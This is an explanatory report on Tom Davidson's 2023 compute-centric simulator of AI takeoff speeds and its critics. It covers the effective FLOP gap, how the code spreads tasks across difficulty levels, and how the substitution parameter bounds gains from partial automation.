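# Critiques of the 2023 Compute-Centric Model of AI Takeoff Speeds

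## What the takeoff simulator computes and what it predicted

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of AI progress. Tom Davidson built it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to estimate how suddenly very capable AI might arrive. It estimates the number of years between AI that could take over a fifth of the mental work in the economy and AI that could take over all of it. In the simulations he published in 2023, the median was about three years.

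*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the reasoning and inputs behind the simulator. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, and its announcement, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes the accompanying website. The site includes a playground where anyone can change an input and see how the forecast changes.

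The model extends Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with biological brains to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then projected when someone would use that much in a training run. Davidson kept this method and added the help that AI might give to AI research along the way.

### The terms

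Davidson uses "takeoff" for an earlier period than many people do. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Davidson's own model that way. Davidson guesses that this later period would take under a year, but his three-year figure does not include it.

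Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so even a plumber's job includes some cognitive tasks, such as making sense of what the plumber sees. He acknowledges that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. At 5%, one isolated success such as self-driving cars could count as the start of takeoff, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that pays for human labour, so he estimates that automating a fifth of the labour is worth about $10 trillion a year. When he wrote, he thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

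AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could finish those changes within a year if they made it a priority. They need not have made the changes yet. The forecast is therefore about what AI could do, and its actual use in the economy might lag well behind.

Davidson measures AI progress by the computation used to train AI, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and 1e36 means a 1 followed by 36 zeros. Because better algorithms get more out of each operation, he multiplies the number of FLOP by the efficiency of the software, relative to 2020 algorithms, and calls the product effective compute. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

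Davidson's best guess is that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take 1e36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. In this model, AGI means an AI system, or a group of systems, that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The largest training run he mentions had used about 3e24 FLOP, so better algorithms, cheaper chips and more spending would together have to make up a factor of about 300 billion. AI that can perform the first 20% of tasks should need much less training compute than AGI. The ratio between the two requirements, which takeoff has to cover, is called the effective FLOP gap. Davidson's best guess for this gap is 10,000, which puts the 20% mark at 1e32 FLOP.

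To automate a task, an AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough runtime compute (computing power for running trained AI) to operate copies in place of everyone who does the task today. The second condition seldom matters much in the simulations, and a calculation in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows why. If someone trains an AGI with 1e32 FLOP over four months, the hardware used handles about 1e25 operations a second. A tenth of that hardware could run 100 million copies at 1e16 operations a second each.

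With his best-guess training requirement of 1e36 FLOP, Davidson estimates that roughly 10 trillion copies of AGI could be run. Training takes so much more compute than running a copy that anyone with enough compute to train AGI has plenty to run it. The exception is if training AGI takes relatively little compute. Davidson worries about this for requirements below 1e28 FLOP, where the same calculation, with the compute needed to run each copy held fixed, gives only about 10,000 copies.

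"Wake-up" is the point when investors recognise AI's value and start investing much faster. Davidson places it when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year by the arithmetic above. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the single date as a modelling simplification of what would really be a gradual change.

### One step of the simulation

The simulator moves through time in steps. At each step it first works out the effective compute in the largest training run:

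effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and fast growth in any one of them can carry the total for a while.

Effective FLOP determines the share of tasks AI can perform. The share is 20% at 1e32 effective FLOP and 100% at 1e36, and the simulator interpolates between these points. It then checks that there is enough runtime compute for the AI copies and assigns those tasks to AI.

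*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account on a development copy of the website, sets out three core production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each turns capital (machines and equipment), human labour and effective compute into output, given the share of tasks that AI has taken over. People whose tasks go to AI move immediately to the remaining tasks, and the AI copies soon produce more than the people they replaced. The remaining human tasks limit how much this raises total output, and a single number, the substitution parameter rho, sets the strength of that bottleneck.

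Davidson reserves a fixed share of tasks for capital, meaning machines rather than people or AI, so even an unlimited supply of AGIs would not produce unlimited output. In software research, the computers that run experiments fill this role.

The output of the two research functions then improves the technology, with diminishing returns. Davidson takes this part from semi-endogenous growth models, in which research effort drives progress but each doubling of the technology takes more effort than the last. He fits the strength of the effect to historical data, in which each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research came with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software research, each doubling of cumulative spending came with about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, though this figure relies on what Davidson calls a shaky estimate of past spending.

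In the simulator, a larger economy spends more on chips, so if AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. Better software, better chips and more money make the next training run bigger. AI then takes over more tasks, including research tasks, so each step of the simulation begins with faster research than the one before.

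Human investment in research also grows, and it grows faster after wake-up. Before wake-up, the people and equipment in hardware research grow at about 4% a year and the labour in software research at about 20%. Afterwards, the rates are 17% and 25%. The increase is much larger for hardware than for software, but hardware progress responds slowly because the returns depend on all the research ever done, and one year's increase adds little to that total. If annual spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, the growth of the cumulative total takes about eight years to pass 10%. The contributions of people and AI multiply, so if people double the research input and AI doubles it again, the total input quadruples.

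### From eight years to three

The simplest version of the forecast needs only a division. Imagine that companies build ever more capable AI but use it purely for demonstrations, so that it never helps with research or production. Davidson estimates that human investment alone would raise the effective compute in the largest run by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly a tripling. A gap of four orders of magnitude then takes

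4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

The half is an average over two phases. At first the pace is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because developers can devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. Once that share stops growing, the pace drops to about 0.4. A short gap therefore benefits more than in proportion: Davidson reckons that two orders of magnitude would take only two to three years, since a larger share of the chips covers half the distance. (He describes the growth of this share both as a tripling each year and as a growth rate of 72%. The two do not match, since continuous growth at 72% is closer to a doubling. The lower figure comes nearer to reproducing his 0.7.)

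The full simulator treats human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, which lengthens takeoff to about 12 years without help from AI. Letting AI do research and production work shortens it to about five. This feedback loop makes takeoff roughly two and a half times as fast, and without it the model would not forecast anything near three years at the best-guess gap. Part of the effect comes from assuming that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already do 40% of those in AI research.

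One of the simulator's main inputs is the parallelisation penalty. Davidson's best guess for it is the default value in the playground, according to Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

| Input | What it sets | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | Effective compute needed to train AGI | 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| Effective FLOP gap | Requirement for 100% of tasks divided by requirement for 20% | 10,000 |
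| AGI running cost | Compute to run one copy | 1e16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms |
| Wake-up | Share of tasks automatable when investment speeds up | 6% |
| Substitution parameter (rho) | How far output on automated tasks makes up for scarce output on the rest | -0.5 |
| Parallelisation penalty (lambda) | Exponent on research effort in a given year; lower is a heavier penalty | 0.7 |
| Hardware research returns (r) | Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research | 5 |
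| Software research returns (r) | Doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research | 1.25 |
| Hardware research inputs | Yearly growth before and after wake-up | 4%, then 17% |
| Software research labour | Yearly growth before and after wake-up | 20%, then 25% |
| World spending on AI chips | Pace of growth after wake-up | Doubles about every 3 years |

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* counts sixteen main parameters in the simulator and fifty additional ones, and most of them are educated guesses at best. To deal with this, Davidson used Monte Carlo analysis, running the simulator 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he found plausible.

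Half of the simulated takeoffs lasted less than 2.9 years, a tenth lasted less than 0.8 years, and a tenth lasted more than 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years before the date Bio Anchors gives for AGI with the same distribution of training requirements.

The takeoff figures cover only the runs in which AI reaches full automation by 2100. The spread of dates that Davidson reports implies that between a tenth and a fifth of all runs do not reach it by then. In most of those runs, AGI is presumably very hard to train, which in his model tends to go with slow takeoff. Including them would therefore probably raise the upper end of the range.

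He also gives a personal estimate, which uses his own judgment to adjust the results for things that the simulator leaves out. Its median is again three years, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is wider, from 0.3 to 20 years. Takeoff can also be measured on research tasks alone, from AI that could automate 20% of the cognitive work in hardware and software research to AI that could automate all of it. The median is then longer, at 4.3 years, because the period starts from an earlier point.

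### Why critics quote different dates

The critiques variously give 2040, 2043, 2044 and 2045 as Davidson's date for full automation, partly because his work appeared in stages. He posted a draft on 23 January 2023, according to the listing on *AI Takeoff*. The event page *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* shows that it was still a draft when he presented it at the research centre GovAI in March. Open Philanthropy published a version on 27 June. The headline forecast seems not to have changed between versions, since *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, which dates the report's release to January, already gives a takeoff of about three years and full automation in 2043.

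The larger reason is that some of the dates are medians over thousands of random runs, while others come from a single run with every input set to its best-guess value.

| Source of the figure | Kind of result | Takeoff | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 publication | Median of random runs | 2.9 years | 2043 |
| Development site | Median of random runs | 3.6 years | 2045 |
| June 2023 publication | Single best-guess run | About 5 years | 2044 |
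| Playground, December 2023 | Single best-guess run | | 2040 |

The two single runs should agree, but they differ by four years. A likely explanation is a setting that lets developers trade training compute for runtime compute. A somewhat weaker AI that thinks for longer, or makes many attempts and submits the best one, can match a stronger AI that answers immediately. Full automation then needs a smaller training run and comes sooner. Davidson writes that including this tradeoff shortens his best-guess timeline by about five years. Subtracting five years from 2044 gives 2039, within a year of the playground's 2040.

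Other evidence supports this. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an invited review of the report, objects that the trade was "currently turned off in the model". A later critic who experimented in the playground had to remove it by hand. So the setting was off in at least one version and, it seems, on by default in the public one. That would explain nearly all of the difference between 2044 and 2040.

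It is less clear whether the same setting explains the development site's 3.6 years and 2045. Turning the trade off should push dates later, and 2045 is later than 2043. But Davidson's five-year effect is for the single run and could differ in size across thousands of random runs, and other inputs may also have changed between the two versions. The June text also gives two different thresholds for the slowest tenth of takeoffs, 11 years in one passage and 12.5 years in the table of results.

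People also cite a date around 2030. This comes not from Davidson but from *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which reran the model with much faster growth in effective compute (about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in the original) and an AGI training requirement of about 1e32 FLOP.

These distinctions matter for criticisms such as Kannegieter's, which argues that a heavier parallelisation penalty would move full automation from 2040 to 2045. Both dates come from single playground runs, so the penalty adds five years. Comparing 2045 with the published median of 2043 would wrongly suggest a delay of two years. Kannegieter's claim is also about when AI arrives. The simulator calculates the time between 20% and 100% automation separately, and an objection can delay both milestones equally without changing the three-year gap between them.

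### The critics

The model has had less outside scrutiny than its influence would suggest. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, as of April 2026 nobody had systematically replicated either the model or Bio Anchors, or stress-tested them with hostile assumptions. Most of the detailed criticism comes from three texts.

The invited review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, grades its objections by severity. The most severe concern the evidence on the gap, the missing tradeoff between training and runtime compute, and the way the model multiplies hardware by software. The reviewer agreed to be named, but the document doesn't give a name. Kannegieter, whose review appeared on LessWrong on 22 December 2023, accepts the feedback loop but gives five reasons to expect later dates: worsening training data, the limits of current AI at abstract reasoning,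 weaker economic growth than Davidson expects, wasted effort in parallel research, and a possible war over Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. The third critic, who removed the tradeoff by hand, read the simulator's source code and objected to the way it spreads tasks across levels of difficulty. This critic also doubts that we can learn much about the real world from relationships between the model's variables.

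The critiques differ on whether takeoff would be faster or slower than the model predicts. The invited reviewer thinks there is a good chance that algorithmic tricks the simulator cannot represent will make takeoff come sooner and go faster than Davidson predicts. But if a model of this kind does apply, the reviewer thinks takeoff could be slower, because the gap is probably wider than four orders of magnitude.

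This report starts with the gap and how tasks are spread across it, because the gap sets how far AI has to advance. It then covers the substitution parameter, which determines how much AI speeds things up when it can do only part of the work, and the parallelisation penalty, which determines how much of that extra effort turns into progress. The fourth modelling choice is the trade between training and runtime compute, which can shrink the gap. The report also covers what the simulator omits (new methods, data and delays in putting AI to use), how much the three-year figure depends on any of these, and how the predictions compare with what AI has done since 2023.

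## The gap between partial and full automation, and how tasks are spread across it

Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. *Takeoff speeds report*, the document in which he defends his inputs, ranks the gap second only to the AGI training requirement among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. Nobody could measure the gap in 2023, because no AI could yet do even 20% of cognitive tasks.

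Davidson and his invited reviewer both picture the gap using a map by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Each region is a kind of mental work, such as arithmetic, chess, driving or science, and its height shows how hard that work is for AI compared with people. The water level represents AI's ability, so the water covers more land as AI improves. Davidson makes each region's area proportional to its economic value in 2020. The gap is how far the water has to rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

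### The evidence for four orders of magnitude

Existing training runs limit how large the gap can be. If AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, and a run of 3e24 produced nothing close to 20% automation, the gap must be smaller than 11.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks that even a run 300 times larger, at about 1e27, would fall short of 20%, which lowers the limit to nine.

*Takeoff speeds report* also extrapolates from revenue. The value AI added was doubling roughly every two years, while the largest training run grew about tenfold in the same time. Suppose the systems of 2022 could already do 1% of tasks, which is generous. Getting to 20% takes a little over four doublings, so it needs a run of more than 3e28 FLOP, and the ceiling drops to about 7.5. (The June 2023 summary gives 7.5 as the ceiling implied by the 3e24 run itself. That looks like a slip, since the division gives 11.5.)

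Davidson estimates the size of the gap from how much AI improves with more training. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-2, with algorithms perhaps three times as efficient, so about 2.5 orders of magnitude separate them. He guesses that once AI could do a fifth of language-based tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do the rest, for a gap of five orders of magnitude. He lowers this to four because researchers have since found more efficient ways to scale up, then returns to five because the economy includes more than language tasks. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* applies the same intuition to GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are two orders of magnitude apart. The improvement between them seems smaller than the one from doing 20% of human jobs to doing all of them.

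The board game Go gives a much lower figure. About 2,800 Elo rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training added between 300 and 700 points to the Go program AlphaGo. Crossing that range therefore takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. If the range starts just below professional level, where people can earn money by playing, the figure roughly halves.

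GPT and Go both show progress within one kind of work. To compare different kinds of work, Davidson uses researcher Lukas Finnveden's projections of how larger GPT models would score on a set of benchmarks. In these projections, the models pass 90% on the easiest benchmark with four or five orders of magnitude less compute than on the hardest. Davidson cuts this gap to three, mostly to allow for better scaling, and then adds two because benchmarks vary less in difficulty than real jobs do, since people choose them to challenge current models.

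He also compares two systems of similar size. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), took about 2e23 FLOP to train. The language model GPT-1 took 1e19 FLOP, about four orders of magnitude less. If some valuable tasks need training like AlphaStar's and others only training like GPT-1's, the gap could be very wide.

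Evidence from brain size suggests a narrower gap. Davidson estimates from studies of brain volume and intelligence that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases would make a brain about ten times as large and add about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and an IQ of 155, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large should also train on ten times as much data, so its training takes 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude. But people with big brains don't get more years of childhood, so the data may not need to grow, in which case the estimate falls to one order. Starting from an IQ of 70 and stopping at 125 halves it again, to half an order. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives one or two orders, and comparing them with rats gives four to six.

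Another argument uses horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors for how much an AI has to process before its developers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. If the first useful tasks need a horizon of one second and AGI needs a year, or about 30 million seconds, the gap is at least 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson expects a smaller difference, more like ten seconds against a month, which gives a little over five. He gives this argument little weight because he isn't sure the concept is useful.

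Finally, partially automating a job may be difficult. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks and every job uses 90 of them, but fitting AI into a job is so awkward that no one does it until AI can do 80 of the 90. Almost no automation happens until AI can do nearly all of the basic tasks, and then it happens in every job at about the same time. The definition of "readily" strengthens this effect, because it gives organisations only a year to rearrange their work.

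| Evidence | Implied gap, in orders of magnitude | Davidson's weight (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | Upper bound | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | Tighter upper bound, about 9 | 3 |
| Differences between domains | Over 3, best guess 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | Over 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | Best guess 2 to 3, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | Best guess 3, perhaps 1 | 2 |
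| Horizon length | Over 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller | 4 |
| Overall | About 4, from 1 to 8 | |

The brain figures here are a little higher than those calculated above because Davidson allows for AI being unusually good at some tasks. In his shorter summary, he puts all of the brain evidence at about two. He gives no formula for combining the rows, but the average of the five best guesses, using his weights and counting horizon length as 5, is 4.2.

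The estimate also depends on how much compute AGI takes to train. If training requires only 1e30 FLOP, the ceiling leaves little room for a wide gap, and Davidson's best guess falls to two or three orders of magnitude. At 1e38 FLOP or more, it rises to five or six. Many of the random runs behind the headline three-year median have low training requirements, which rule out wide gaps, so the median gap in those runs is about 3.3 orders of magnitude. Davidson estimates that this alone shortens takeoff from five years to four.

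### Why the reviewer expects a wider gap

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to using progress within a single domain to estimate the gap. The gap depends on how much harder some kinds of work are for AI than others, and by 2022 AI had already overtaken the best humans in some domains while barely starting in others. The time AI took to get from amateur to champion at Go is therefore weak evidence of how much longer driving or science will take. It could make the gap look too wide, because the full range of Go skill is wider than the range that earns money (only the very best players make a living from the game), and much of the range reflects practice and motivation. It could also make the gap look too narrow, because Go is only one domain.

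This logic is right, but removing the row for progress within one domain only lowers the weighted average from 4.2 to 4.0.

The reviewer's objection to averaging is more important. Several of Davidson's figures for the gap are lower bounds, and averaging them gives a number below the highest bound, which is already known to be too low. The brain comparisons are the clearest example. The reviewer accepts that IQ helps predict which jobs people can do, but jobs also differ in how hard they are for machines, independently of the IQ they demand. AI has to cover both kinds of variation, so the gap is wider than a comparison of human brains would suggest.

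Davidson warns that the brain evidence underestimates the gap because it ignores AI's uneven abilities. But he also uses this evidence to argue against a gap much wider than five orders of magnitude, which he says would be hard to reconcile with how IQ varies with brain size. Evidence that only sets a lower bound of two orders can't count against a gap of seven. Once the brain figures are treated as lower bounds, the main remaining reason for an estimate below five is the difficulty of partly automating jobs, and the reviewer doubts that a smaller gap is a good way to represent that difficulty.

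Davidson seems to have accepted some of this criticism. The reviewer refers to a table that gave a single figure of about four for the benchmark evidence. The published version lists a lower bound and a best guess separately, though the overall estimate is still four.

The reviewer points out that differences between tasks can add up, which would widen the gap. If language tasks alone span more than four orders of magnitude of compute, and tasks that need reinforcement learning require another four, then the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement-learning task could be more than eight orders of magnitude apart, provided that people would pay for both.

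But the reviewer's largest figure, at least eight orders of magnitude, covers all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest, while Davidson's gap starts only when AI can automate 20% of them. In his simulator, reaching 20% takes half as many orders of magnitude as going from 20% to 100%, which would leave about 5.3 of the eight for the gap. If the two stretches are equally long, which Davidson thinks is closer to the truth, only four are left. The reviewer's figure is therefore compatible with a gap of four or five orders of magnitude, although eight is a minimum and the true figure could be higher.

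A wider gap means a slower takeoff. With best-guess inputs, the simulator takes about five years to cross four orders of magnitude, or a year and a quarter for each. The critic who read the simulator's source code tried a gap of seven orders with an AGI requirement of 1e39, and takeoff lasted about 8.6 years, which is nearly the same rate. If the reviewer's argument adds one order to the gap, it therefore adds a little over a year to takeoff. (Davidson also finds that a wider gap brings AGI itself sooner if the training requirement stays the same.)

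The timing of AI research automation could offset this. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* notes that takeoff will be shorter than the model predicts if AI can automate AI research early in the transition from partial to full automation, and longer if this happens late. Research takes creativity and deep understanding, which suggests it will be automated late. But it also involves a lot of coding, which a computer can often check automatically, and it has many benchmarks and few physical obstacles. Davidson's model already assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than other work.

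### The curve in the code

The gap fixes only the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate 100%, but the simulator also needs a value for every other share. The values below 20% matter because wake-up happens at 6%.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's summary on the EA Forum, mentions only the tasks between 20% and 100%, where he interpolates. The critic went to the source code for the rest. The code takes the seventh root of the gap, then divides the AGI training requirement by that root a set number of times to get the requirement for each smaller share of tasks.

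Davidson's best guesses are that full automation requires 10^36 FLOP of training compute and that the gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks is a factor of 10^4, so the unit is 10^(4/7), or about 3.7. Dividing 10^36 by this unit seven times gives 10^32 FLOP for 20% of tasks, and dividing nine and a half times gives about 10^30.6 for 5%.

Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks are 1,000 times harder than Davidson believes, but agrees with him about the first 20% of tasks. To enter this in the simulator, they have to raise top to 1e39 and the gap to 1e7, which makes the unit exactly 10.

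| Share of tasks | Formula | Top 1e36, gap 1e4 | Top 1e39, gap 1e7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | top / unit^4 | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | top / unit^7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | top / unit^8.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 6% (wake-up) | interpolated | 10^30.7 | 10^29.7 |
| 5% | top / unit^9.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 0% | top / unit^10.5 | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

The compute required for 20% automation stays the same, as intended, but every level below 20% now requires less. Because the curve is fixed at 20%, raising its top end also lowers its bottom end. AI therefore reaches wake-up with only a tenth as much compute as before, even though this person's view of the easiest tasks hasn't changed.

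In the playground, the critic found that this brings wake-up forward by about two and a half years. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts the growth of effective compute in the original model at about 2.5 times, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, a year. At that rate, lowering the wake-up level by one order of magnitude brings it forward by 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 years, which matches the critic's result.

Wake-up can come sooner even if the 20% level also becomes harder to reach. The critic started with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expects AGI to need much less compute, and changed top from 3e29 to 1e33 and the gap from 1e2 to 1e5. This makes 20% of tasks about three times as hard to reach. But the wake-up level falls by almost half an order of magnitude under the formula, and wake-up comes earlier in the simulator.

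### Two stories and a modified curve

The critic rewrote the function so that the compute requirements for automating less than 20% of tasks no longer depend on the gap. Automating 10% of tasks always needs about 14% of the compute for automating 20%, and automating 5% needs about 3.7%. The bottom of the curve sits at 1%. The requirement for 50% of tasks is a weighted average, with about 0.5% of the weight on the AGI requirement and 99.5% on the 20% requirement. The critic chose these numbers to match the original curve at Davidson's best guesses, so the two versions differ only when the inputs change.

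The critic compared them using two scenarios. In one, scaling up language models is enough to automate the first 20% of tasks, but the last ones need huge reinforcement-learning runs like AlphaStar's. This is the change to 1e39 and 1e7 in the table above. With the original code, wake-up comes sooner and brings investment with it, so 20% automation arrives earlier than before, and takeoff lasts about 8.6 years. With the modified code, the early milestones don't move and takeoff lasts 11 years.

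The modified code changes the lower part of the curve, but it also raises the compute AI needs to do half of all tasks. At these settings that requirement is about 5e36 FLOP, roughly 50 times the original 1e35, which delays much of the help AI gives to research during takeoff. Both changes contribute to the extra 2.4 years, and we can't tell from the critic's runs how much each one adds.

In the other story, 20% automation still takes 1e32 FLOP, but then someone discovers a trick that takes AI to full automation with almost no additional compute. The critic has in mind something like chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The gap is now about 1, so the unit is also about 1, and every level on the original curve moves to 1e32 FLOP. Wake-up therefore takes about 20 times as much compute as it did before, because of a late discovery about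 the hardest tasks.

| Effect of the trick | Original code | Modified code |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up | 3 years later | No change |
| Full automation | A little over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| Length of takeoff | Just over 9 months | About 0.1 years longer than that |

Here the choice of curve changes the date of full automation by about two years but barely affects the length of takeoff, because takeoff is short on either curve when there is almost no gap.

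The problem is thus more serious for forecasts of when AI arrives than for the length of takeoff, except when the gap is wide. It doesn't affect Davidson's single best-guess run, where the two curves agree, but it could affect his random runs, which draw many different gaps. If the critic's curve is closer to the truth, takeoffs across wide gaps last longer than the simulator predicts. That would mostly raise the upper end of Davidson's range and would probably change the three-year median much less.

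### Are tasks bunched together?

According to the critic, Davidson replies that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably more bunched together below it too. This is a reasonable starting point for someone who doesn't know why the gap is wide. If AI's abilities are simply very uneven, some tasks should be unusually easy and others unusually hard, so a wide gap above 20% is a reason to expect a wide spread below it.

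Davidson's reply is much less persuasive when there is a specific reason for the wide gap. If we learn that scientific research needs very long training horizons, for example, we learn nothing about whether AI can sort invoices. The critic adds that a separate input for the gap above 20% would have little point unless tasks might be spread differently there. The code assumes that the two spreads always change in exactly the same proportion, which is a stronger claim than Davidson's reply supports.

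*Takeoff speeds report* explains that the simulator makes the climb from about 1% of tasks to 20% half as long, in orders of magnitude of compute, as the climb from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guess is that the earlier climb is about as long as the later one, or longer, but he kept it shorter to make the simulator more flexible. If AGI needs 1e30 FLOP and the climb from 20% to 100% spans four orders of magnitude, equal climbs would mean that AI could do 1% of tasks at 1e22 FLOP. Developers had passed that level long before the report, yet AI was earning far less than the $500 billion a year that 1% of tasks would be worth.

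The shorter climb only partly solves this. With the same inputs, the code sets the requirement for automating 5% of tasks at about 3.7e24 FLOP. That is just above the largest training run Davidson mentions, and he thought AI at the time could do less than 1% of tasks. The underlying problem is that such a low AGI requirement is incompatible with a gap of four orders of magnitude, and Davidson's own best guess for that case is two or three. When the critic adjusted the curve to match Davidson's stated beliefs about the earlier climb, full automation came a little over two years sooner.

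The length of the earlier climb matters even more when the model is used in the opposite direction. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* starts with the share of AI research tasks that systems could automate in late 2024, which it takes to be about 2.5%, and works upwards to estimate the AGI requirement. It uses two orders of magnitude for the climb from 1% to 20% and four for the rest, and describes both as Davidson's central estimates. But the first figure comes from his code, and his own guess for that climb is at least four orders of magnitude.

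When the compute needed for AGI is estimated by working upwards from less capable systems, any error in the earlier part of the range carries over in full. If a system trained with 1e27 effective FLOP can do 1% of tasks, a total range of six orders of magnitude puts AGI at 1e33, while eight puts it at 1e35. The update uses eight in its conservative scenario. It also suggests that the share of tasks AI can do should rise more smoothly with each order of magnitude, though using a smoother curve changed the date of full automation little. This test gives some reassurance about the curve's shape, but less about how many orders of magnitude it should span.

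In the update's main run, AI systems suddenly become able to automate about 20% of research tasks in 2025. The update attributes this jump to the shape of the original curve and expects the real increase to be smoother. *Takeoff speeds report* says that other curves would change the results somewhat and suggests trying some, but Davidson suspects that the size of the gap matters much more than the curve's shape.

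### How to check a forecast for this problem

The test is to multiply the AGI training requirement and the effective FLOP gap by the same factor in the playground, which keeps the level for 20% of tasks fixed, and check whether the wake-up date moves. It should not, unless there is some reason to think that the easiest tasks have become easier. With the original curve, wake-up comes about ten months earlier for every order of magnitude added to both inputs. The date of 20% automation is a less reliable sign because it depends on investment as well as the curve.

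Anyone who wants to replace the curve can edit the code in Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, a public repository labeled a work in progress. A rougher fix is to change the wake-up threshold. With the AGI requirement at 1e39 and the gap at 1e7, raising the threshold from 6% of tasks to about 11% makes wake-up occur at the same amount of compute as under Davidson's best guesses.

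## How far automated tasks can make up for those people still do

How quickly AI crosses the gap depends partly on how much it speeds up research and production while people still do some of the work. A lab with unlimited AI programmers might still have to wait for the few people who decide which experiments to run. In the Full Takeoff Model, the substitution parameter, rho, sets how strong these bottlenecks are.

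### The formula

The simulator combines tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a standard tool in economics. In its simplest form, with all tasks equally important,

output = (average over tasks of work^rho)^(1/rho)

If rho is 1, output is the average amount of work per task, so extra work on one task fully makes up for a shortage on another. As rho falls to 0, the formula becomes a product, known as Cobb-Douglas. Doubling the work on half the tasks then raises output by 41%, however uneven the mix already is. Below 0, a shortage of work on some tasks limits output, and even unlimited work on the others can raise it only to a ceiling. Davidson's best guess for rho is -0.5. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is 1/(1 - rho), or about 0.67 at that value.

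Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1-x) times as much work. AI does at least as much on each of its own tasks, so total output rises by at least 1/(1-x). If the supply of AI is unlimited, the automated tasks drop out of the average, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The human tasks alone then set the limit, and output rises by at most

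1/(1-x)^(1 + 1/(-rho))

The 1 in the exponent comes from people moving to other tasks, and the 1/(-rho) comes from the abundance of AI. The exponent is 3 at Davidson's best guess for rho, -0.5. It is 1.8 when rho is -1.25, which the critic who read the simulator's source code tried in one experiment.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum increase in output | Maximum, rho = -0.5 | Maximum, rho = -1.25 |
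|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 3.5 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 12 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 63 times |

Where output falls between the minimum and the maximum depends on how many AI copies developers run. With half the tasks automated and rho at -0.5, output rises by a factor of 4.6 if each AI task gets ten times as much work as each human task, and by a factor of 6.6 if it gets a hundred times as much. Davidson expects developers to get well above the minimum in research, because after wake-up he lets AI for software research use up to about a fifth of the world's compute. With rho at -1.25, the tenfold ratio already raises output by a factor of 3.3, and the maximum is 3.5, so running more copies adds almost nothing.

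### What this does to the length of takeoff

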